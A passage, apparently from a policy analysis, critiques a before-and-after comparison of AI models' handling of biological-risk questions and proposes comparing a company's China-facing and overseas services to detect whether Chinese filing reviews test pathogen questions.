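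The subtraction removes changes that affected everyone, such as better training methods, but it works only if both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount. That assumption would be doubtful now, because DeepSeek has just adopted its own policy on biological risk and would probably have changed its models anyway. The comparison also includes very few companies, and asking each model more questions would make its score more precise without fixing that problem.

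Testers could look for the effects of China's filing process without any new rule, because services offered only abroad do not go through it. Where a company runs the same model in separate services for China and for other countries, a tester could ask both the same questions in the same language. The answers should differ on political questions but much less on biology, since the published standard requires no questions about pathogens. If the service in China refused far more biology questions than the one abroad, that would be the first public sign that officials test for them during the filing.
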